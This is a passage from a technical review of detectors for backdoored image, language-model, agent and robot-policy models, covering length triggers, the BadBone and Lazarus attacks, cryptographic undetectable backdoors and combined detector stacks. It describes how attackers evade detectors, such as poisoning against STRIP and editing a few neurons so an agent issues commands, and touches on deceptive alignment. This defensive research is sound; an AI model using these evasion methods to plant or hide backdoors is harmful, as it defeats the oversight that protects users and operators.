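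Wang, Zhang and colleagues instead compared four output-side methods, with no activation-based detector. ConfGuard caught nearly all the triggered inputs, whatever the form of the trigger, because every attack had a long, fixed payload. The two studies used different triggers, payloads and measures, so they don't establish which kind of detector is better.

*What the Model Cannot See* (2026) tested output checks and internal probes on the same language-model backdoors. It reports that the output checks failed on the best-hidden backdoors, while the probes still found a faint signal.

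### A trigger made of length

Wen and colleagues tested three output-side defences on models that sorted news articles by topic but always chose the attacker's topic once the input reached a certain length.

The trigger was the input's length, so ONION had no suspicious words to delete. At its most aggressive setting, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 90.5%, but only because the deletions shortened the average input from 100 tokens to 89.9, which put some inputs below the trigger length. The same deletions would also damage clean inputs.

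BAIT correctly left the clean models unflagged, but on the models with a 90-token threshold it either stopped without a result or returned an unrelated string. The length trigger may not be the only reason for this failure, since BAIT relies on the links between a payload's tokens and the payload here was a single topic label.

The version of STRIP in this test made 15 copies of each input, added about 60 tokens of clean text to each copy, and measured the entropy of the model's first output token. The table gives the average entropy for 50 inputs in each length range.

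| Original length | Approximate length after the addition | Clean model | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–34 tokens | 85–94 | 0.98 | 1.04 |
| 35–44 | 95–104 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 45–54 | 105–114 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| 55–64 | 115–124 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| 65–70 | 125–130 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

The entropy fell sharply once the longer copies were well past the 90-token threshold. This drop shows that the model has a backdoor, even though none of the original inputs was long enough to trigger it. STRIP would therefore flag many clean inputs of around 65 tokens if it were used as a runtime detector, and a 95-token input that did activate the backdoor would look much the same.

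The result also depends on the trigger being a minimum length rather than an exact one. If the backdoor worked only at exactly 90 tokens, adding 60 tokens to a triggered input would switch it off. Replacing words, as STRIP-ViTA does, would keep the length roughly constant and might avoid both problems, but Wen and colleagues did not test this.

They did find that the length signal was easy to read inside the model. They trained a probe on activations to distinguish inputs of at least 90 tokens from inputs of at most 65. In the backdoored model, its AUROC was 1.0 at every layer. But a probe trained on the clean model also distinguished them almost perfectly in the early layers, and its AUROC was still 0.90 at layer 34, so knowing that an input is long isn't enough to tell whether length has activated a backdoor.

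The researchers also knew the trigger when they trained the probe. An unsupervised detector such as Mahalanobis distance would have to detect that the signal was unusually strong near the output. If its trusted set contained only short inputs, it might flag every long one, even in a clean model. Wen and colleagues did not test any detector of this kind.

Wen and colleagues suggest that a defender who suspects a length trigger can test for it more directly by giving the model similar texts of different lengths and looking for an abrupt change in behaviour. They also showed that the distance between tokens, as the model represents it, can activate the backdoor. When they doubled that distance without changing the text, the model chose the attacker's topic for 81.7% of inputs with 30 to 60 tokens, up from 24.2%. Tripling it raised the figure to 100%.

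Some payloads would be easier to catch than the trigger. Another backdoor from Wen and colleagues revealed the system prompt, the operator's private instructions to the model, once the input was long enough. The operator knows that text, so a filter could search every reply for it. The filter would catch every leak they counted as successful, because they counted only replies that contained the exact prompt. It would miss a paraphrased or encoded copy.

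### Robots doing unfamiliar tasks

Robots make it harder to distinguish a backdoor from a change of task. A vision-language-action policy is a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. *TMT* (2026) tests a detector of the same name, along with ten others from both families, on three backdoors in such a policy:

- **BadVLA.** A white patch in the image disrupts the task.
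- **GoBA.** A particular object in the scene makes the robot pick up that object instead of the one requested.
- **DropVLA.** A red dot in the image together with the word "carefully" in the instruction makes the gripper open.

The detectors learned normal behaviour from clean runs of three simulated tasks and then monitored seven other tasks. The table gives the share of triggered runs flagged, followed by the share of clean runs. A single alarm at any step flagged the run.

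| Detector | Evidence | BadVLA | GoBA | DropVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | Outputs | 22.6% / 0% | 4.0% / 0% | 0.8% / 2.0% |
| TeCo | Outputs | 0.6% / 7.7% | 5.7% / 0.9% | 6.0% / 1.6% |
| DUP's detector | Activations | 0% / 0.3% | 4.9% / 0% | 1.6% / 2.0% |
| TrustVLA | Activations | 100% / 0.6% | 18.0% / 50.9% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| TMT | Activations | 100% / 0.6% | 83.4% / 8.6% | 73.6% / 0% |

The two detectors designed for robots caught BadVLA most easily. GoBA was harder to catch because the robot still moved sensibly towards an object, though it was the wrong one. Reading activations was not enough by itself. DUP's detector reads them and had worked well on text classifiers, but it caught almost nothing here. Its AUROC against BadVLA was 0.001, which means it rated almost every triggered run as more normal than almost every clean run.

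On GoBA, STRIP separated triggered runs from clean ones well, with an AUROC of 0.940, but it caught only 4% of the triggered runs because its threshold was set on three tasks and did not suit the other seven. When the detectors could learn from clean runs of every task, STRIP caught 80.4% of triggered runs and flagged 3% of clean ones, though its AUROC rose only to 0.949.

TMT has two parts. One learns what the input tokens look like in clean runs, and the other learns to predict how activations change from one layer to the next. The activation part made nearly all the detections on unfamiliar tasks. It caught 83.4% of GoBA runs by itself, while the token part caught 0.6%.

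However, the published comparison gave TMT an important advantage because it tested detection of an attack that TMT had already flagged once. Before the test on unfamiliar tasks, the token part had flagged a triggered run on a familiar task, and TMT used that run to choose which layer change to monitor, without needing a human label. If the first triggered input arrived during an unfamiliar task, TMT could rely only on the token part, which hardly ever detected GoBA there.

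The other detectors' results also varied between robot policies. On GoBA, DUP's detector caught 62.3% of triggered runs on a policy called π0.5 and 67.0% on another called VLA-Adapter, with false positive rates of 13.0% and 6.3%. STRIP caught 15.3% on π0.5 and 3.7% on VLA-Adapter.

Detection worked better on a real robot arm. On two tasks that the detectors had not seen, with 30 runs per task, TMT caught every GoBA run and raised no false alarms. RND, an older anomaly detector adapted to read only the robot's physical state, did equally well. The redirected arm may have moved differently enough for a detector to detect the attack without access to the model. In simulation, however, RND caught only 0.6% of GoBA runs on unfamiliar tasks and flagged 37.4% of clean ones.

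### Running costs

The researchers left STRIP and TeCo out of the real-robot test because both methods needed too many predictions for each camera image. Tests that alter the input generally have this problem, though hardware makes a large difference. STRIP took 3 milliseconds per image on the H100 graphics card in Lyons Keenan and colleagues' test and 40 milliseconds on the older RTX 3090 that Ma and colleagues used.

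Comparisons on the same card are more informative. On the H100, TeCo took 64 milliseconds even though it made fewer predictions than STRIP, probably because creating the damaged images takes most of that time. TeCo was also slower than functional attribution with 250 sets of weights. On the RTX 3090, Beatrix took 0.035 milliseconds per image because it uses activations that the model has already computed. SCAn took 13.6 seconds because it refits part of its statistical model for every new image.

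The differences are larger for language models. ConfGuard added almost nothing to the response time, while ONION doubled it, partly because Wang, Zhang and colleagues had the model answer both the original and the filtered prompt. ONION also needed 1.3 gigabytes of extra memory for GPT-2, and CleanGen needed 7 gigabytes for its reference model. In the separate test on Gemma 2, functional attribution took about 120 times as long as the activation-based detectors.

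The table lists the detectors with the best evidence of catching each type of trigger in these tests. The overhead figures come from different machines, so they are only rough.

| Trigger | Detector family | Evidence | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern in an image | Output-based (STRIP) or activation-based (Beatrix) | F1 of about 92% for STRIP and 97% to 98% for Beatrix | 3 to 40 ms for STRIP, 0.035 ms for Beatrix |
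| Separate trigger for each image | Activation-based (Beatrix, TED) | F1 of 97% to 99.8% for Beatrix; STRIP's results conflict | 0.035 ms for Beatrix |
| Slight warp of an image | Weight-based (functional attribution) | DER of 0.94, compared with 0.58 for STRIP; no activation-based detector tested | 15 to 120 ms |
| Fixed tag in a prompt | Activation-based | AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97 on Gemma 2 | About 0.1 s |
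| Profession mentioned in a prompt | Weight-based (functional attribution) | AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.45 to 0.76 for activation-based detectors | 12 s |
| Word, sentence structure or style, with a long fixed payload | Output-based (ConfGuard) | 97% to 99% caught on Llama, with 2% to 8% false positives | 0.02 s |
| Input length | No reliable runtime detector | ONION and BAIT failed; STRIP also reacted to clean inputs | Not applicable |
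| Object in a robot's view | Activation-based (TMT), after an earlier detection | 83% caught, with 9% false positives | 3.4 ms per step for the token part |

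## What must an attacker know or control to defeat each detector?

The researchers who built most of these backdoors had no particular detector in mind. A real attacker may have read the paper describing the detector and may control much more than a few training examples.

An attacker who controls training can also poison the data, and one who can replace the finished weights can substitute a model they trained elsewhere. A detector that can be defeated by poisoning data alone therefore also fails against attackers with either of these stronger kinds of access.

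### Poisoned data only

An attacker who can only add training examples still chooses the trigger and the payload, and that choice is sometimes enough to defeat a detector the attacker doesn't know about. For example, STRIP and Neural Cleanse can both miss a trigger that works only on certain source classes, and ConfGuard can miss a payload with no fixed wording.

Gao and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about STRIP's blending test. The attacker used poisoned examples to make the model's predictions uncertain on blended images that contained the trigger. This took 6,600 poisoned images, compared with 600 for the backdoor alone. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of images, and accuracy on clean images was 86.6%, compared with 87.3% for an ordinary backdoor with the same trigger. Clean and triggered images had similar prediction entropies, so STRIP could no longer separate them.

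But the attack raised the entropy of clean images. It was always above 3.0 bits, the entropy of an even split between eight of the ten classes. With the ordinary backdoor, the average was 1.11 bits and the standard deviation 0.31, so the new values were more than six standard deviations above that average. They also no longer followed a normal distribution, and the same thing happened on traffic signs. A defender could have seen that something was wrong with the model before any triggered input arrived, though not which inputs carried the trigger.

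Gao and colleagues tested only one version of this attack and did not measure how often the check on clean images would flag a model with no backdoor. An attacker who expected that check might use a less complete disguise to leave a fainter trace.

The changes to the training data that let backdoors evade BAIT also either worsened the model's ordinary replies or made the backdoor less reliable.

All these attackers controlled at least a tenth of the training set, a far larger share than Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The tests don't show whether someone who can only post text on the web could design a backdoor to evade a particular detector.

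### Control of training

An attacker who controls training and knows the defence can make triggered activations look ordinary to many internal detectors, including some the attacker did not target. The Gemma 2 backdoor trained against Mahalanobis distance is an example, though functional attribution still caught it. Haselhorst and colleagues found that hiding their backdoor from activation-matched finetuning made it much less reliable.

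An attacker can also plant a backdoor that stays inactive until the customer adapts the model. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) did this with image models that other people download. In their scenario, the customer keeps the model's weights fixed and learns a border of pixels, which goes around every image and steers the model towards a new task. The backdoor works only if the image has both a learned border and the trigger.

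The attacker must be able to train the model, or fine-tune an existing one, before the customer gets it. The attacker also needs images similar to the customer's, and the customer must follow the provider's advice on matching the model's old classes to the new ones. The attacker does not need the customer's data or influence over the border. Nothing in the training targeted a particular detector.

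The trigger was a white patch covering 0.2% of the image. After customisation for CIFAR-10, a backdoored ResNet50 model put 98.7% of triggered images in the attacker's class, compared with 12.4% for a clean model. Before customisation, one backdoored model put 0.10% of triggered images in the target class, the same as a clean model and about what chance would give with 1,000 classes.

However, some of the published figures on dormancy look wrong. The backdoored ResNet50's reported error rate on triggered images before customisation is 24.16%, identical to the clean model's, but the backdoored model misclassified about 28% of images without a trigger.

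That higher error rate is itself evidence of the backdoor. The backdoor cut ResNet50's accuracy on its original task from 76.2% to 72.0%, which a customer who knew the published accuracy could notice. On the customer's own task, the backdoored model did far better than the clean one (91.0% compared with 51.6%) because the attacker had trained it on similar images, and few customers would see that as a warning.

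### What BadBone's dormancy explains

Yang, Wen and colleagues tried six defences, three of which scan a model for backdoors:

- **Neural Cleanse** passed all six backdoored models it examined, with anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.45. The threshold is 2.
- **ABS**, which stimulates individual neurons and looks for any that force a particular class, also passed all six.
- **MNTD** trains 50 classifiers on examples of clean and backdoored models. Nearly all of them flagged the two models of a type called BiT-M-RN50, but between 2% and 40% flagged each of the four ResNet models.

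The other three defences try to remove a backdoor. In one ResNet50, the trigger still worked on 99.1% of images after NAD was applied. CLP stopped the attack on a ResNet18 but cut its accuracy on the customer's task from 77.5% to 52.1%. D-BR left the backdoor in place and cut accuracy to 13.9%.

The paper attributes most of these failures to dormancy. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* goes further, saying the scans take place before customisation. But Yang, Wen and colleagues ran all three scans on the customised models, with the learned border in place and the trigger working almost every time, so dormancy can't explain why those scans failed. Neural Cleanse's failure may have more to do with CIFAR-10, the dataset on which it also did worst in the BackdoorBench comparison.

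A backdoor that stays dormant until the model is customised should still evade a scan that looks for the trigger's effect before then. Dormancy does not protect it from a runtime detector, which examines the customised model when the trigger is present. BadBone's trigger is a fixed patch that works on any image, which is the kind STRIP handles best. However, the six defences tested did not include STRIP or any other runtime detector.

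### Lazarus edits a few neurons

An attacker who edits weights can act after the developer has finished every test. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called Lazarus that makes a language-model agent issue a chosen command when a trigger appears. The attack uses dormant neurons, which have almost no effect on the model's ordinary predictions.

The attacker needs write access to the model file and enough computing power to run the model and adjust a few neurons. An insider could have this access, as could someone who has broken into the account or storage system that holds the file. The attacker does not need the training data, the system prompt or control of the machine that will run the agent. The attacker may not need much expertise either, since Claude Code, a coding agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, discovered the central idea by itself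 in February 2026.

Changing seven neurons was enough to plant a backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter model, and fitting the edit took 23 example sessions. The payload, a harmless print command, appeared in at least 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger. It appeared in none of more than 2,000 sessions without the trigger, so the true rate there is probably below 0.15%. The triggers were ordinary strings in the user's request or in a tool's output.

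The attack was less reliable on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, succeeding in 51.0% of triggered sessions with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. These figures also come from recorded sessions in which the test supplied the earlier payload tokens before checking the next one, so success could be lower when the model must write the whole command itself.

Ordinary benchmarks do little to reveal a backdoor. The clean Qwen model completed 41 of 88 terminal tasks, and two edited versions completed 37 each. Each model attempted each task only once, so chance could easily account for a difference of four.

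The location of the edit also matters for activation-based detectors. Lazarus changes only the final feed-forward block, so until the payload begins, every earlier layer produces the same activations as in the original model. In those layers, a detector's only evidence of the attack is the trigger's text, which can be an ordinary date or company name. A detector that monitors individual neurons in the final block might do better, because the edited neurons barely activate on clean inputs.

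Two other defences have a similar gap. As published, WeightWatch leaves out the last three layers, so it would not monitor the layers that Lazarus edits. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner recovers triggers from training data that the model has memorised, and a direct edit may leave no such data to recover.

### Finding the edit in the weights

Zeng and colleagues tested two ways of finding edited models without the original for comparison. In the first, an AI agent had up to two hours to inspect each model, with no hint about the attack. They used 114 edited models and 103 clean ones.

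| Auditor | Models | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 clean | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 clean | 2 | 96 | 5 |

When either agent said a model had been edited, that was strong evidence that it had been. But Astra never declared a model clean, and a third of the models that Opus declared clean had been edited.

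The second method, a statistical detector, combined five measurements of the neurons in the last layer. It found 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and wrongly flagged three of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean models, the actual false positive rate could be from about 2% to 26%. At 9.7%, a model-sharing site that scanned 10,000 clean uploads would wrongly flag about 970.

This detector also benefited from its designers' knowledge of the attack. Three of its five measurements detect patterns that Lazarus creates, and the edited models in both the training and test sets were versions of the same three models. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI 'sleeper agents'*, Kevin Kirkwood, the security chief at the software company Exabeam, objected that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner can catch an attacker who designs around it. The objection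 is fair, because the paper guarantees detection only for edits that use one neuron for each payload token.

Comparison with the original weights is harder to evade. If a file is supposed to be an exact copy of an official release, any difference shows that someone has changed it, whatever the attacker knows about detectors. If the file is a fine-tuned version, the defender has to separate the attacker's changes from legitimate ones. Zeng and colleagues expect defenders to be able to do this because fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas Lazarus makes large changes to a few groups of weights.

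In Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, who worked on Lazarus, said that reliable detection requires comparing a model with its original. The defender needs a trustworthy original to do this, and the main detection tests did not measure how well the comparison works on fine-tuned models. According to *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), comparison with an original, detection without one and forensic investigation address related but different questions.

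The table sets these results beside those for other detectors. A dash marks a combination that none of these experiments covered.

| Attacker's access | Knows the defence? | Output-based runtime detectors | Activation-based detectors | Scans for a trigger or payload | Detectors that use weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data only | No | STRIP fails on source-specific triggers | Most miss a profession used as a trigger | Neural Cleanse can miss large or source-specific triggers | WeightWatch catches most triggers tested |
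| Poisoned data only | Yes | STRIP fails, but clean images reveal a problem | – | BAIT narrowly misses after changes to 40% of the data | – |
| Control of training | No | STRIP often misses triggers made for each image | Beatrix and TED catch those triggers | Neural Cleanse and ABS pass BadBone | – |
| Control of training | Yes | – | Triggered activations can look ordinary to many of them | – | Functional attribution caught one disguised backdoor |
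| Direct weight edits | No | ConfGuard could miss a payload as short as Lazarus's (untested) | Layers before a Lazarus edit show no change | Microsoft's scanner may have no memorised trigger to find (untested) | 91% of Lazarus edits found, with 10% false positives |
| Direct weight edits | Yes | – | – | – | – |

The last row is empty, so the best guide to an attacker who writes the weights with a detector in mind is theory.

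### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a contractor to train a loan-approval model. The contractor plants a backdoor and then sells applicants a tiny change to their application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

The first construction uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. The backdoored model checks each input for a valid signature and changes its answer if there is one. Without the secret key, finding an input on which the backdoored and original models differ is as hard as forging a signature. For a scheme with 128 bits of security, that takes about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts, or 10²² years at a billion attempts per second.

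An attacker can plant a "black-box undetectable" backdoor in any classifier, provided that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist. "Black-box undetectable" means that no efficient test can expose the backdoor by giving the model inputs and looking at its outputs. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

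Reading the weights does not make it any easier to find an input that activates this backdoor, so trigger inversion can't succeed against it, even though Neural Cleanse uses the weights to guide its search. A defender who reads the weights might still recognise the signature check, because the construction does not hide it.

Hiding a backdoor from someone who can read the weights is harder, and the proof covers a much narrower class of models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer whose weights are random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces those numbers with others that look just as random but contain a secret pattern. Telling the two apart would require solving a lattice problem, the kind that underlies encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. A second construction, for one-layer networks with a different activation function, relies on another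 unproven assumption about how hard a problem is to solve.

In these narrower models, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even given the weights, the training data and the random numbers. But the same secret change activates the backdoor on every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change learns how to activate it on others. A defender could avoid the problem by supplying the random numbers and requiring proof that the contractor used them. This suits a contractor who only provides computing power, but works less well for one hired for expertise.

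Modern networks also start from random weights, but training then changes all their layers. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore call the result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive that training. They did prove that any network can be rewritten so that further training by gradient descent leaves it unchanged, which would preserve a signature-based backdoor. But a customer who tried to fine-tune such a network would notice that it didn't change.

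### Runtime detection as a game

These proofs concern a defender who must judge the model alone. A runtime detector also gets the triggered input, which makes its task easier. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, describe that task as a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the detection strategy, chooses a distribution of inputs D and an original function f from a class of functions F.
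2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f on x*, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must decide which. The defender sees the function's full description and can draw more examples of its answers.

The class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if a single detection strategy wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

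The trigger in step 2 must be random. If the attacker could choose f after seeing the trigger, they could start with a function that already had an oddity at the trigger and remove it. For some classes of functions, the defender could not then tell the original function from the backdoored one.

For a defender with unlimited computing time, the best possible confidence is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(VC(F) · ε))

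where Θ means "up to a constant factor". VC(F), the VC dimension, is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. For rules that label a number 1 if it exceeds some cut-off, the VC dimension is 1. Such a rule can give a single number either label, but it can never give the smaller of two numbers a 1 and the larger a 0.

If a backdoor changes ten answers in a million, ε is 0.00001, and the defender can be nearly certain only if the VC dimension is well below 100,000. The VC dimension also determines how many examples it takes to learn a function in the class, so defence is about as hard as learning when computing time is unlimited.

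The proof builds its detector from a learning algorithm. Suppose ε, the share of inputs on which the backdoored function differs from the original, is one in 1,000. The defender draws many separate samples of about 200 inputs and labels them with the suspect function. The learning algorithm then uses each sample to predict the answer for the incoming input. At least 80% of the samples will contain no input on which the two functions differ. If the VC dimension is small enough, most predictions will match the original function, so the defender flags the input when the majority prediction differs from the suspect function's output. Activation-matched finetuning works on a similar principle, since its ordinary prompts are also unlikely to contain the trigger.

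The general version of this strategy takes exponential time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient detector exists too. Christiano and colleagues constructed an artificial class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, so the reverse is not always true.

### When looking inside helps, and when it can't

With decision trees, using internal evidence can be faster than learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input, and each path through the tests ends in an answer. If inputs are uniformly random, only one in 1,024 follows a given path of ten tests. A backdoor that changes very few answers must therefore involve a long path, and the original tree is unlikely to use a long path on a randomly chosen trigger. The detector flags inputs that follow an unusually long path. It needs no examples and takes about as long as running the tree once.

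Looking for rare events inside a function does not always reveal a backdoor. Thomas Read found a logical formula that differs from a simple original on only one of its 2ⁿ possible inputs, the trigger. On random inputs, every gate in the formula receives each combination of incoming values at least one-eighth of the time. No gate receives an unusual combination on the trigger, so a detector that examined each gate separately would miss it. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form exposes the rare event.

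No such trick is enough for general circuits. Christiano and colleagues proved that the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. Indistinguishability obfuscation scrambles programs so that no efficient observer can tell which of two programs with identical behaviour a scrambled version came from. Under these assumptions, an attacker can hide the change at x* so well that no efficient detector does noticeably better than guessing. The defender in this game has the whole circuit and the triggered input, so the result applies to detectors that read outputs, activations or weights.

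### From worst cases to trained networks

These impossibility results show that an attacker who designs the function can hide a backdoor, but not that training on poisoned data would ever produce one so well hidden. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that data poisoning would usually leave detectable signs, citing the spectral signatures that Tran and colleagues found in activations. Christiano and colleagues think their obfuscated construction is unlikely to arise in ordinary training, though they consider it much more plausible that a trained network could be obfuscated in an informal sense.

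A defender may also know more than the game allows. In the obfuscated circuit, a defender who had the secret key used to build the function could easily find the trigger. The closest equivalent for a trained network is its training data and the record of its training. A developer checking its own model would have these, but someone who downloads a model usually would not.

The encouraging results come from a game that picks triggers at random, whereas real attackers choose them. Christiano and colleagues raise this problem for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model learns to cooperate only when it detects that it is in training. That behaviour doesn't have to work for a random trigger, so a detection strategy that relies on randomness might fail. They also doubt defences based on learning in this case, because similar learning would have produced the deception. They expect that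 detectors which examine how a model reaches its answer would transfer better, but they know of few examples.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Even if some backdoors are undetectable, a defender can try to make them harmless. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggested averaging the model's answers over many noisy copies of each input. This works if the correct answer varies smoothly with the input and the noise is much larger than the change that activates the backdoor. An attacker who knows the noise level can prepare by using a larger change.

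Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, proposed a method that does not depend on the size of the trigger. They compare it to washing hands, which removes germs even if no one can see them. The defender asks the model several randomised questions and uses the responses to work out the answer to the original question, without ever asking it directly.

For example, suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeping only the last two digits, and gives wrong answers on a randomly scattered 15% of inputs. To compute 37 + 45, the defender picks a random number, say 80, and asks the program for three results:

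- 37 + 80 = 17
- 45 − 80 = 65
- 17 + 65 = 82

The random number cancels out, leaving 82, the right answer. If each request has a 15% chance of error, all three results are right at least 55% of the time. The defender repeats the process with new random numbers and takes the most common answer. A wrong answer planted at 37 + 45 has almost no effect, because the defender rarely asks that question.

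This approach needs no access to the model's weights and makes no assumption about how the attacker planted the backdoor, but its proofs assume that the correct answers to the task are close to a linear function, a polynomial or a type of yes-or-no function that includes shallow decision trees. Nobody knows how to break tasks such as recognizing a frog or writing a reply into random questions of this kind. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day work on real models.

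CleanGen already does something similar for language models, but without a proof. It stopped the code-injection backdoor with too few replacements to raise an alarm. The user was safe, but the operator would not have learned that the model contained a backdoor or that someone was trying to use it.

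## Does combining detectors give defence in depth?

Even a good runtime detector misses some triggered inputs, and an attacker who knows how it works may be able to evade it entirely. The usual answer in security is defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) defines as having multiple protections, so that a system can stay safe even if some fail. How much combining backdoor detectors helps depends on whether they miss the same triggered inputs.

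### Three ways to combine two detectors

A defender can flag an input if either detector fires, or only if both do. The defender can also build a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute checks every input and passes the suspicious ones to a detector that needs more compute for the final decision.

Suppose detector A misses 10% of triggered inputs, detector B misses 20%, and each flags 1% of clean inputs. If the defender acts when either fires, a triggered input escapes only when both miss it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, a study of defences against jailbreaks, give the share that escapes as

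a·b + ρ·√(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

where a and b are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated. Here the formula becomes 0.02 + 0.12ρ. The pair misses 2% of triggered inputs if the failures are unrelated and 8% at a correlation of 0.5. It can never miss more than 10%, because A catches the other 90% by itself, and it misses exactly 10% when B catches nothing that A missed.

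The correlation in that worst case is only 0.67. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) gives the maximum correlation as √(a(1 − b) / (b(1 − a))), where a is the smaller miss rate and b the larger, so the maximum is below 1 whenever the rates differ. In this example, even a correlation of 0.5 removes three-quarters of the benefit of adding B.

| Rule | Triggered inputs missed | Clean inputs flagged | Computation |
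|---|---|---|---|
| Either fires | 2% if misses are unrelated, 8% at a correlation of 0.5, 10% at full overlap | 1% to 2% | A and B on every input |
| Both fire | 28%, 22% and 20% in the same three cases | 0% to 1% | A on every input, B only where A fires |
| Cascade: a cheap detector that misses 2% and passes on 5% of clean inputs, then B | 20% to 22% | 0% to 1% | Cheap detector on every input, B on about 5% |

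If A and B each have a 1% false positive rate, the either-fires rule gives a total rate of 1% when they flag the same clean inputs and 2% when they never flag the same ones. Comparing the pair with A alone at 1% is therefore unfair. A defender who can tolerate only 1% in total may have to set each detector's threshold for a false positive rate of about 0.5%, and both detectors would then miss more backdoored inputs.

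Requiring both detectors to flag an input suits heavy traffic better. If each detector wrongly flags 1% of clean inputs and their false alarms are independent, both will wrongly flag only 0.01%, or 100 per million instead of 10,000. But a trigger gets through if either detector misses it.

A cascade runs a slow detector only on inputs that a fast one flags, so it makes the same kinds of error as a rule that both detectors must flag an input, but takes less time. The average time per input is the fast detector's time plus the slow detector's time multiplied by the share of inputs passed on. With 0.1 seconds for an activation-based detector, 12 seconds for functional attribution and 5% of inputs passed on, the average is 0.7 seconds. The fast detector's threshold can be loose because its false alarms only add computation.

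### After an attacker has defeated one detector

Suppose an attacker finds out which triggered inputs A misses and sends only those. B's miss rate on them is the joint miss rate divided by A's miss rate. If the failures are unrelated, that is 2% divided by 10%, so B misses 20% of them. At a correlation of 0.5 it misses 80%, and at full overlap it misses all of them. B's published miss rate of 20% is therefore a poor guide to how well it backs up A.

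The attacker might instead redesign the backdoor so that A misses every triggered input. The correlation term in the formula is then zero, and the either-fires rule misses whatever B misses. That is still 20% if the redesign didn't affect B, though the defender still has to handle A's false alarms. Under the other two rules, the attack succeeds every time. An attacker facing a cascade needs to defeat only one stage and can choose the easier one.

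Early work on adversarial examples showed that combining several weak detectors may not produce a strong one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) combined three detectors and flagged an input if any of them fired. The combination was not much more secure than a single detector, because inputs that evaded one often evaded the others.

### What makes failures independent

Developing detectors separately does not guarantee that they will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic software experiment in which Knight and Leveson compared programs that different people had written to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard cases.

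Yang found a similar pattern in checks on AI agents' actions, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their failures were unrelated, both would have missed the same action in 1.1% of cases, but this happened in 5.2%. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but the rules and one judge both missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected from unrelated failures. The rules don't use a language model, which probably explains why they and the judge mostly failed on different actions.

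Yang also converts joint misses into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(√(a·b))

Detectors A and B are equivalent to two layers (n = 2) if their failures are unrelated, and to 1.29 layers if their failures have a correlation of 0.5. When Yang counted referring an action to a person as a miss, any two judges were equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 layers, while the rules combined with a judge were equivalent to between 1.86 and 2.09. Choosing judges from different companies helped little.

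In Yang's test, a detector's accuracy didn't reliably show how much it added to the others. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. Independence wasn't sufficient either, because the rules missed 52.9% of one set of actions, mostly of kinds they didn't cover. The test had no attacker adapting to the checks, and it was too small to prove that the rules and judges fail independently.

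Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven defences around the language model Vicuna and tested them against an attacker who knew the defences and optimised jailbreaks against them. One defence, a separate model that classifies prompts and replies, stopped nearly all the attacks. The best of the other six let through 65% of attacks on its own. Together, those six let through 57%, more than the 47% predicted from their separate results. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member alone.

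In that study, two probes reading different layers of the same network had the highest correlation of any pair, 0.646. This only weakly supports the advice against pairing detectors that read the same activations, because two runs of the same attack with no defence had a correlation of 0.620. Most of the overlap therefore came from some harmful requests being easier to get answered than others.

False alarms also accumulated more than expected. When the seven defences ran separately on 100 harmless prompts, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of them, but running all seven together led to 83 refusals. Some defences change the prompt or how the model generates its reply, and together they caused refusals that none had caused alone. The 2% upper limit in the worked example therefore assumes that the detectors only observe. CleanGen, which replaces tokens, would change the reply that a later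 detector examines.

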